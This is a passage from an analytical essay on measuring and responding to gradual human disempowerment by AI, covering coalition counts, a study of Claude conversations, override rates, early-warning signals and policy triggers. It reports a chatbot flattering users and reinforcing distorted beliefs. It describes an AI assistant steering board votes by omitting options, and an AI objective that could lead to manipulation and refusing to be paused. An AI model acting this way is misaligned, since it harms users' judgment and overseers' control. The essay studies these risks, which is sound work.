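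Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power, and expects it to concentrate in a small elite instead. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the people who own the machines, and that governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. He thinks all humans could lose power even if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

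Defenders of the hypothesis reply that nominal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for "His Majesty", but the king no longer sets the taxes or decides how to spend the money. That history partly supports Davidson, though, because kings noticed they were losing power and resisted. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his powers and was executed after losing it. An elite that still controlled the most capable AI would presumably fight too, with a better chance of winning. For everyone else, it may make little difference whether power passes to AI or to a few dozen people. A measure that only distinguishes human control from AI control would miss the concentration of power that Davidson expects.

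Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict and political organizing that new technologies tend to provoke. The scenarios therefore describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, makes the related point that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Davidson adds that people will understand a gradual problem better as it develops and can respond then, with AI's help.

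The earlier cases support these objections only in part. Opposition to social media did arise, but Australia's age limit came fourteen years after the pediatricians' warning. In the factory towns, the damage was gradual and the data were public, yet economists took about a decade to study it. Gradual disempowerment would also weaken the usual means of responding, such as strikes, which have little force against an employer that doesn't need the strikers.

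*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end human civilization or human control of it, argues that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to either. A measure of people's current influence therefore can't show whether they could regain influence they have lost.

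### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), who work at the American research institute RAND, take their measures in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

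One proposal is to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who is in them. A five-person board that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three of its members. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems take over seats.

| AI members | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
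| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The number of all-human coalitions falls fastest at the start, from ten to four with the first AI member, while the number of all-AI coalitions stays at zero until the third. Tracking all-human coalitions therefore reveals humans' loss of say two seats earlier than waiting for a coalition of AIs that could outvote the humans.

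With two AI members, the three humans can still decide alone, but only if they all agree. If the AIs always vote together, they settle every question on which the humans are split. If the humans each voted yes or no at random, they would all agree a quarter of the time, so the two AIs would decide the other three-quarters. Two humans who always voted together would have the same advantage, but two copies of one AI model are much more likely to vote together. Counting the possible majority coalitions misses this difference because it ignores how likely members are to vote together.

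Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which human agency erodes. The board in the table illustrates AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. In human disenfranchisement, people drop out. If the board shrinks to three humans because software now does the work of the other two, its minimal coalitions have two members instead of three. They are still all human, so the change shows up only in the measure of size. The third route would be illustrated if the board then let an AI approve every purchase under $1 million. The AI alone would be a decisive coalition for those purchases, so the distribution of decisive coalitions would change although the board's membership would not.

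The remaining route is agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but shapes the options people vote on. Suppose the five human members of a hospital board are choosing among a clinic, more ambulances and a laboratory.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Clinic | Ambulances | Laboratory |
| Two | Ambulances | Laboratory | Clinic |
| One | Laboratory | Clinic | Ambulances |

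In two-way votes, the clinic beats the ambulances by 3 to 2, the ambulances beat the laboratory by 4 to 1, and the laboratory beats the clinic by 3 to 2. An AI assistant that drafts a two-option proposal can therefore choose the winner by leaving out the third option. If it omits the laboratory, the board builds the clinic, and if it omits the ambulances, the board builds the laboratory. This works even though all ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans and every member votes honestly.

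Real preferences rarely form such a neat circle, but a shortlist also matters whenever it leaves out the option most members would have preferred. Human officials have always had this power over the committees they serve, so the AI should be compared with a human secretary. For one decision in twenty, the board could have a person list the options without seeing the AI's list, then record how often members chose something the AI had left out.

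The model also has an end state, which Moon and Boudreaux call terminal, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This can happen without AI. A founder with 51 percent of a company's voting shares is the only minimal coalition in every shareholder vote, yet she can still sell her shares. The mathematics therefore describes how concentrated power is, but not whether anyone can reverse it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons to expect that people could not take back control from AI. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. The last two can be true long before the model's end state, so an organization could be unable to take back control while the coalition counts still showed no problem.

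### Disempowering conversations with Claude

An all-human board may still contribute little if its members repeat what a chatbot told them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, looked for this kind of loss in individuals. Two of the four researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

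They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the wildlife she cares about, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

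Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is severe. The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. One AI model screened out those with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest.

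| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, about health and wellness | about 5% |
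| The same, about software development | under 1% |

Of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common at the severe level, at about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent). Usually the AI had emphatically agreed with what the user already suspected, rather than inventing something, and the user had then built on its answer. Users who regretted their actions had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and later made remarks such as "it wasn't me". At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, this rate would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

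Rare events are hard to count accurately. The rating model's scores were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If it wrongly rated just 0.05 percent of harmless conversations as severe, those 750 errors would account for about two-thirds of the 1,140 severe cases. The counts of actual harm, however, may be too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell the chatbot. The results cover only Claude, and about 60 percent of the conversations used a model that is now more than a year old.

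The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Changes in topic can't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model halves the complaints, the worrying share rises from 4.0 to 4.7 percent even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same.

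Users gave above-average approval to the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Approval was also above average when a user had adopted a distorted belief, and fell well below average only where the signs of harm often included regret. These results are a reason to doubt that users' complaints will provide the warning. They also fit the version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson finds more convincing than the original. In that version, companies compete to sell AI that flatters people and plays down distant risks, and most customers prefer it.

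The study measures something much narrower than gradual disempowerment. A person could think clearly in every conversation with a chatbot and still have no influence on her employer or her government. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection between the two, which they don't test: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output reflects human values less well.

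### Telling helpful use from displacement

Figures on how much people use AI are much easier to collect. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website, gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society as signs of gradual disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that many such measures do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write their code, programmers may have lost control of their work, or they may be building things they couldn't build before. Boudreaux reports that he can now make apps and simulations he never expected to make, and feels that his agency has grown. Usage figures therefore measure exposure, much like Blinder's scores for offshoring, and measuring harm requires a further number.

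Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. These measures come closer to showing how much say people keep, but override rates are ambiguous. The invented figures below are for an office that reviews 1,000 AI recommendations.

| | At first | After the AI improves | After reviewers get careless |
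|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Overrides | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 2 | 42 |

Overrides fall from 40 to 8 in both cases, even though one office is working better than before and the other has stopped checking. The forum post proposes telling them apart by sending reviewers examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. With 50 planted errors, the attentive reviewers would catch about 40 and the careless ones about 8. The *British Medical Journal*'s 1998 test of its reviewers worked the same way.

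A comment on the post points out that planted errors test only whether a reviewer notices failures that someone has already thought of. But a reviewer may notice a problem and say nothing because she fears liability, or report it to managers who take months to respond. An office could cover part of this gap by tracking each planted error until somebody corrects it.

Another proposed repair is to measure power mathematically. A well-known version, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, asks how much a person's choice of action determines what happens next. If she has N actions that each reliably lead to a different outcome, her empowerment in bits is

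log₂ N.

Eight such actions give 3 bits. A remote control with 1,000 working buttons would give about 10 bits, but someone who doesn't know what the buttons do has gained very little. The forum post uses a similar example to show this problem with the idea, and suggests also asking how well people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can carry out a particular vision has more control than one who generates fifty images and picks the best.

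Formal measures have a further weakness if developers train AI to raise them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective of this kind and reports possible side effects, including an AI that manipulates people's beliefs or sometimes refuses to let them pause it. These problems matter less if people use the measure only to track how much say humans keep.

The post also suggests interviews and asking people whether they feel disempowered. Interviews can help explain a usage figure, but self-reports may be unreliable, because users in the Claude study who had adopted false beliefs were happier than average with their conversations. Of these repairs, planted errors seem most likely to serve as a leading indicator, because they measure whether people still exercise judgment while they still have the authority to act on it.

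### Warning signs from ecology

Ecologists have looked for signs of approaching collapse that don't require detailed knowledge of the system. In a 2009 review in *Nature*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues described several that should appear before tipping points in systems as different as lakes and the climate. A clear lake that receives more and more fertilizer may look unchanged for years and then turn murky within a season. Before that happens, the lake should recover more slowly from small disturbances such as storms, an effect called critical slowing down.

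Let α be the rate at which a system returns to normal after a disturbance, and σ the size of the random shocks that keep hitting it. In the simplest model, the variance of its ups and downs and the correlation between one year's value and the next (its autocorrelation) are

variance = σ² / (2α)

autocorrelation = e^(−α).

As the tipping point approaches, α falls toward zero and both quantities rise. Researchers can therefore look for slower recovery in ordinary fluctuations instead of waiting for a large shock.

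| | Far from the tipping point | Closer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate α, per year | 1 | 0.25 |
| Time to recover about two-thirds of the way | 1 year | 4 years |
| Variance, with σ = 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Social data seldom allow this analysis for courts, newspapers or the share of decisions that people make, though it would be very useful there. Rising variance alone is weak evidence, because bigger shocks also cause it. If σ doubles while α stays the same, variance quadruples, as in the table, but autocorrelation doesn't change. Something like this seems to happen in financial markets. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that prices became more variable before crashes but showed no slowing of recovery. Markets produce some of the longest and most detailed records in social science, so the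 analysis is unlikely to work better on shorter series.

Most social series are far too short. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of a major ocean current, detecting a rise in autocorrelation takes about 75 years of data at a point where 50 years are enough to detect a rise in variance. Suppose a researcher has 20 yearly figures from each column of the table, or 40 years in all. The difference in autocorrelation is 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.25, so even a fourfold slowing would fall short of the usual threshold of two standard errors. Monthly figures help less than one might expect, because each mostly repeats the one before.

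The formulas also assume that conditions change slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover. ChatGPT is four years old, and an institution that needs four years to recover from a shock would barely have finished reacting to its release. Most of these series also have strong trends. A researcher has to remove them before measuring the fluctuations, and different ways of doing so can give different results.

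Having many possible signals makes false alarms more likely. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* lists variance, autocorrelation, recovery rate and several others. If a researcher checked ten independent signals that each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Early warning signals have a mixed record even in the natural sciences. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* notes that indicators typically perform well for some systems and poorly for others, and *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes the link between slowing down and real ecological collapses as subtler than the theory suggests. Gradual disempowerment may not involve a tipping point. If people hand over a few more decisions every year, there is no threshold for the system to approach, and these signals might never appear.

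Organizations can measure recovery directly, though, by creating a small disturbance themselves. A tax office could switch off its AI system for one day each year and record how long the staff took to process a standard batch of returns correctly. If the batch took four hours in the first year and eleven in the third, the office would know, without fifty years of data, that it was losing the ability to work without the system. The drill would test only the staff's skills. The coalition counts are better suited to showing whether anyone still had the authority to leave the system switched off.

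## Turning a warning into action while it can still help

Australia's age limit for social media and the American tariffs on Chinese goods both came well over a decade after the first warnings. In both cases, nobody had the job of checking whether the warning was right, and nobody had agreed on what to do if it was, so a more eloquent warning would probably not have shortened the delay. Governments have tried several ways of assigning both tasks, with mixed results.

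### Collecting data before the argument starts

The school survey that detected American girls' growing sadness was useful because students had answered the same question since 1999, before anyone blamed phones. A survey that starts after a dispute begins has no earlier answers for comparison.

Companies will report unflattering facts if the law makes them. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, although the law required only disclosure. Some of that drop may not have been real. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitor readings, which did not always show the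 declines factories had claimed.

Several American bills would apply the same idea to AI and jobs. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). It would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs and hires every quarter to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. The bill went to a Senate committee. As of August 3, 2026, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI law, which concerns intimate images shared without consent. New York is closer to enacting such a requirement. In late August, supporters were urging the governor to sign a bill that would make private employers report AI's effects on their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information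 Act* (2026).

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a research brief on six such bills, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. New York's experience suggests that employers won't try. Since March 2025, the state has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation is a reason. Companies filed about 750 notices in the first few months, and none ticked the box. A manager may not know why a job disappeared, and gains nothing by blaming AI. Layoff counts would also miss beginners who were never hired and changes in people's tasks. Experts consider changes in tasks a more likely result than mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

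It would be better to ask employers for facts they already know, such as each new hire's occupation. Alaska has long had employers list workers' occupations in their unemployment insurance reports, so the burden seems manageable. The data collection also needs lasting funding, which the federal layoff survey did not have.

### Access to what companies know

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, is the most ambitious attempt to open companies' records to outsiders. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population visit each month. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, these companies have to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or to elections, and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Under Article 40, researchers ask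 the company directly for public data, but a national regulator has to approve any request for internal data.

Researchers could begin applying for platforms' internal data on October 28, 2025. That day, Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague, prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election, applied for TikTok data on paid political content. The Irish authority that decided on the application refused it nearly four months later. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that the application failed on five of seven counts. The applicants could not prove that they were qualified researchers, although they worked full time at Dutch universities, because their documents were not in one of the authority's official languages.

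Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, his notes on a conference talk. Much of the work falls on Ireland, a small country whose regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025. TikTok approved about three-quarters of the requests it received for public data, while X rejected about three-quarters, Bruns notes. The Commission has since fined X.

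Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They applied before most of the official guidance existed, and they think access to such sensitive records should carry a heavy burden of proof. Approvals may well speed up, but applicants also have to specify the data they want, and they can't request a study they don't know exists. In 2021, for example, no researcher could have requested Meta's abandoned experiment on people who stopped using Facebook. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but so far these are superficial.

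Medicine has a partial remedy. Since 2007, American law has required companies to register most drug trials publicly and report the results, so that they cannot hide unfavorable trials. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that sponsors had reported results within the one-year deadline for only 41 percent of trials, and had reported them at all for 64 percent. Even so, the public register lets outsiders see which results are missing. A similar register of platforms' large experiments on their users would make Article 40 much more useful.

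The law has no category for AI systems, so the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a search engine in August 2026. This may let researchers request ChatGPT's internal records, but only to study the systemic risks that the law covers, which don't obviously include an employer's decision to stop hiring beginners.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1974 to 1995 the US Congress had its own office for studying the effects of technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, approved each study, and the staff produced about 750 reports. One of them, *Automation of America's Offices* (1985), had a chapter on office work moving abroad, almost twenty years before the issue came up in a presidential campaign. *Technology and Structural Unemployment* (1986) described how displaced factory workers often stayed out of work for long periods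 or took lower pay, a problem most economists still played down in 2000.

The office therefore saw some of these problems early. But Congress had the 1986 report for fourteen years before it voted on trade with China, and the program for workers who lost their jobs to imports was still far too small when they needed it. A standing office ensures that warnings are checked, but no one is required to act on its reports.

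Those reports often took two years, and critics complained that Congress had usually moved on by then. Some Republicans also resented the office's skeptical studies of President Reagan's missile defense plans. The party won both houses in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and the office, which cost about $22 million a year and had few voters supporting it, was easy to cut. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it. The British and German parliaments have had similar offices since around 1990. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, expanded its own technology assessment work.

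### Monitoring after release

Drug regulators expect trials to miss some harms, because a trial of a few thousand people can't reveal a side effect that occurs in one in ten thousand. So they collect reports from doctors and patients after a medicine goes on sale. In August 1998 American regulators approved a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in babies. By the following July they had 15 reports of vaccinated babies with an unusual bowel obstruction. Health officials suspended the vaccine, and its maker withdrew it that October.

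The painkiller Vioxx was sold for five years from 1999, although it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A trial had given an early hint of the risk in 2000, but reports from doctors were little help because few would suspect a painkiller when an older patient had something as common as a heart attack.

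Delayed structural harms mostly resemble the heart attacks linked to Vioxx. Graduates failed to find jobs and newspapers closed long before AI, so no single case reveals whether AI caused it. The registries that Orben and Matias propose would therefore miss many of these harms. After Vioxx, Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to build a system that searches insurance and medical records for patterns that no single doctor could see. The equivalent for AI would be a yearly survey of the same workplaces, courts and schools that records when each one adopts AI and how heavily it is used there.

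### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a value of an indicator, set in advance, at which people take an agreed action. Setting it in advance means that people argue about what would count as serious harm before anyone knows which side the data will support.

Since 1970, American unemployment insurance has had a trigger for extra weeks of benefits. It takes effect in a state when the share of insured workers claiming benefits passes a set level and is also at least 20 percent above its average for the same season of the previous two years. A lasting harm eventually looks normal under the second condition, because it raises the baseline it is compared with. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer far enough above its recent average, and the extra weeks were about to stop while jobs were still scarce. In 2010 Congress let states look back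 three years instead.

A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The jobless rate is a sensible trigger for helping people who have lost their jobs, but it is a late and incomplete sign of trouble for entry-level workers. The hypothetical trigger below uses the payroll figures on young workers instead.

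| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations, with the list of occupations frozen |
| Baseline | November 2022; by June 2026 the shortfall was 19 percent |
| Threshold | A shortfall of at least 25 percent for six months in a row |
| Confirming evidence | In a government survey, young workers' job growth is at least 8 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, up from 2 points in 2022–2024 |
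| Action | Within 90 days, the government pays a third of first-year wages for additional beginners in exposed occupations, in half of the country's local labor markets, chosen at random |
| Expiry date | The subsidy ends after two years unless beginners' employment has grown more in the subsidized areas; an unused trigger lapses at the end of 2029 |

The shortfall grew by 4 points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach 25 percent around November 2027 and meet the six-month condition in the spring of 2028. The confirming survey matters because the payroll firm's clients aren't typical employers, and because even well-tested triggers misfire. The economist Claudia Sahm designed a rule for sending households money automatically when unemployment rises half a percentage point above its recent low. The rule had matched every American recession since 1970, but it went off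 in the summer of 2024 and no recession followed. The government would subsidize only half of the areas and compare them with the other half to learn whether the remedy works.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose officials see one chance in four that AI is closing off entry-level work for good. If it isn't, they expect readings to scatter around 19 percent, and if it is, around 31 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 points either way. By the C/(C + L) rule, they should act when the shortfall exceeds

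25 + 3 × ln(3C / L),

where C is the cost of a false alarm, L is the cost of a miss and ln is the natural logarithm. The 25 is the midpoint between 19 and 31. The 3 in front of the logarithm is the variance, 36, divided by the 12 points between the two averages, and the 3 inside it comes from the odds of three to one against harm.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Harmless cases that set it off | Real harms it misses |
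|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 28.3% | 6% | 33% |
| 3 times as high | 25.0% | 16% | 16% |
| 9 times as high | 21.7% | 33% | 6% |

At the current pace, moving from the middle row to the last would bring the action forward by about nine months. C also depends on the action, so one indicator can have several thresholds. An extra survey of employers costs little and could start at 22 percent. A tax on replacing workers with AI would do more damage if the alarm were false, so it might not start until 28 percent.

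Publishing a threshold gives people a reason to manipulate the number. An employer who expected the subsidy in April might put off hiring beginners in January, which would widen the gap that triggers the subsidy. The law could weaken that incentive by also covering people hired in the previous six months, but some of the money would then go to hires that would have happened anyway. Firms could also retitle jobs to move them into a subsidized occupation.

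A target can still do good when people game it. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours, and a suspicious number of patients left in the last few minutes. Yet Jonathan Gruber and colleagues later found that the target had shortened waits and reduced deaths. A second indicator that nobody is paid to influence, such as how long graduates take to find their first job, would help officials notice manipulation.

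### Minimum human participation and the way back

The measures that Moon and Boudreaux take from social choice theory could also supply triggers for action. For high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, they suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. On a five-member board that decides by majority, requiring every winning group to include at least two humans would allow only one AI member, because two AIs could win with a single human vote. Requiring at least one human would allow two AI members.

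Such a rule is easy to check and slows the replacement of people who vote. It doesn't stop an AI from choosing the options, or people from approving whatever reaches them. RAND is also developing "agency audits" that governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. An audit would also have to cover the organization using the model, since the same model may advise doctors at one hospital and overrule them at another.

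Moon and Boudreaux's proposal to test reversibility is more promising. They want organizations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. The Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro went through an unplanned test in March 2019, when a cyberattack disabled its computers. Its plants switched to manual work and paper, and some retired employees who remembered the old methods came back to help. The company recovered, but ten years later fewer people with that experience might have been available.

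An agency can lose this kind of expertise without any visible change in its daily work. Suppose it needs 30 people who can decide cases without AI and has 40. If a tenth of them leave each year and it trains no replacements, it has 36 after one year, about 32 after two and 29 after three. Training three new people a year would keep the number at 30 or above, and a yearly drill without the AI would test their skills. If the number fell below 30, a rule could stop the agency from handing more decisions to AI until it had trained more staff.

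These precautions cost money every year and look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong. They make sense for a court or a power grid, but a company that uses AI to write advertisements has little need for them.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) for putting less effort into spotting particular harms and more into being able to cope with whichever ones arrive. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. They also think nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to AI's risks, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to calculate them from.

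That objection applies to the threshold formula, where the one-in-four chance of harm was invented. But an official who declines to estimate a probability still has to decide when to act, and her choice implies an estimate. Writing that estimate down at least lets others dispute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", a definition they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. They propose support for the free press and fair labor markets, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and the reporting of adverse events, among other measures. Most of these would help whatever AI turns out to do, so the strategy overlaps a good deal with early detection. The disagreement is mainly about whether an early sign of harm could justify restricting the technology, which Narayanan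 and Kapoor are reluctant to do.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on reforming institutions. They regard institutions as a source of stability, but criticize people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and try to shield them from AI. For a court with too many filings, reform would mean using software to check every citation and simplifying the procedure for small claims, whereas a purely defensive court might ban AI-written documents. Such reform could leave people without lawyers better off than before AI, which an early-warning system cannot do.

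Resilience has a good record in computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars in damage, but governments didn't restrict access to computers in response. Companies learned to patch software quickly and pay outsiders who found flaws, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for being good at these.

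Worms also differ from delayed structural harm. A company knows when a worm has attacked it, and its security staff can still do their jobs afterward. But a town that loses its newspaper also loses the people who would have reported on the consequences. A resilience strategy that relies on institutions like newspapers gets weaker as the harm grows, and more so if AI also weakens voting and consumer choice, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

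One response is to protect the work an organization does instead of the organization itself. Since 2018 the BBC has paid for about 150 reporters at local news companies across Britain, on condition that they cover councils and other public bodies. This doesn't save any particular newspaper, but the funding doesn't disappear when advertisers leave, because it comes from the license fee that households pay. A government could cut the fee, but that is unlikely to happen for the same reason that advertisers leave, so the scheme is still a useful backup.

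Another approach is to prioritize protecting the institutions that notice and respond to harm, such as statistical agencies, courts and the local press, and to make some decisions while they still work well. If a legislature passes a law in 2027 that triggers payments when an indicator crosses a threshold, it doesn't need to be as attentive in 2035, provided that someone still calculates the indicator and pays out the money. A later legislature could still repeal the law, or leave it in force without funding, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment.
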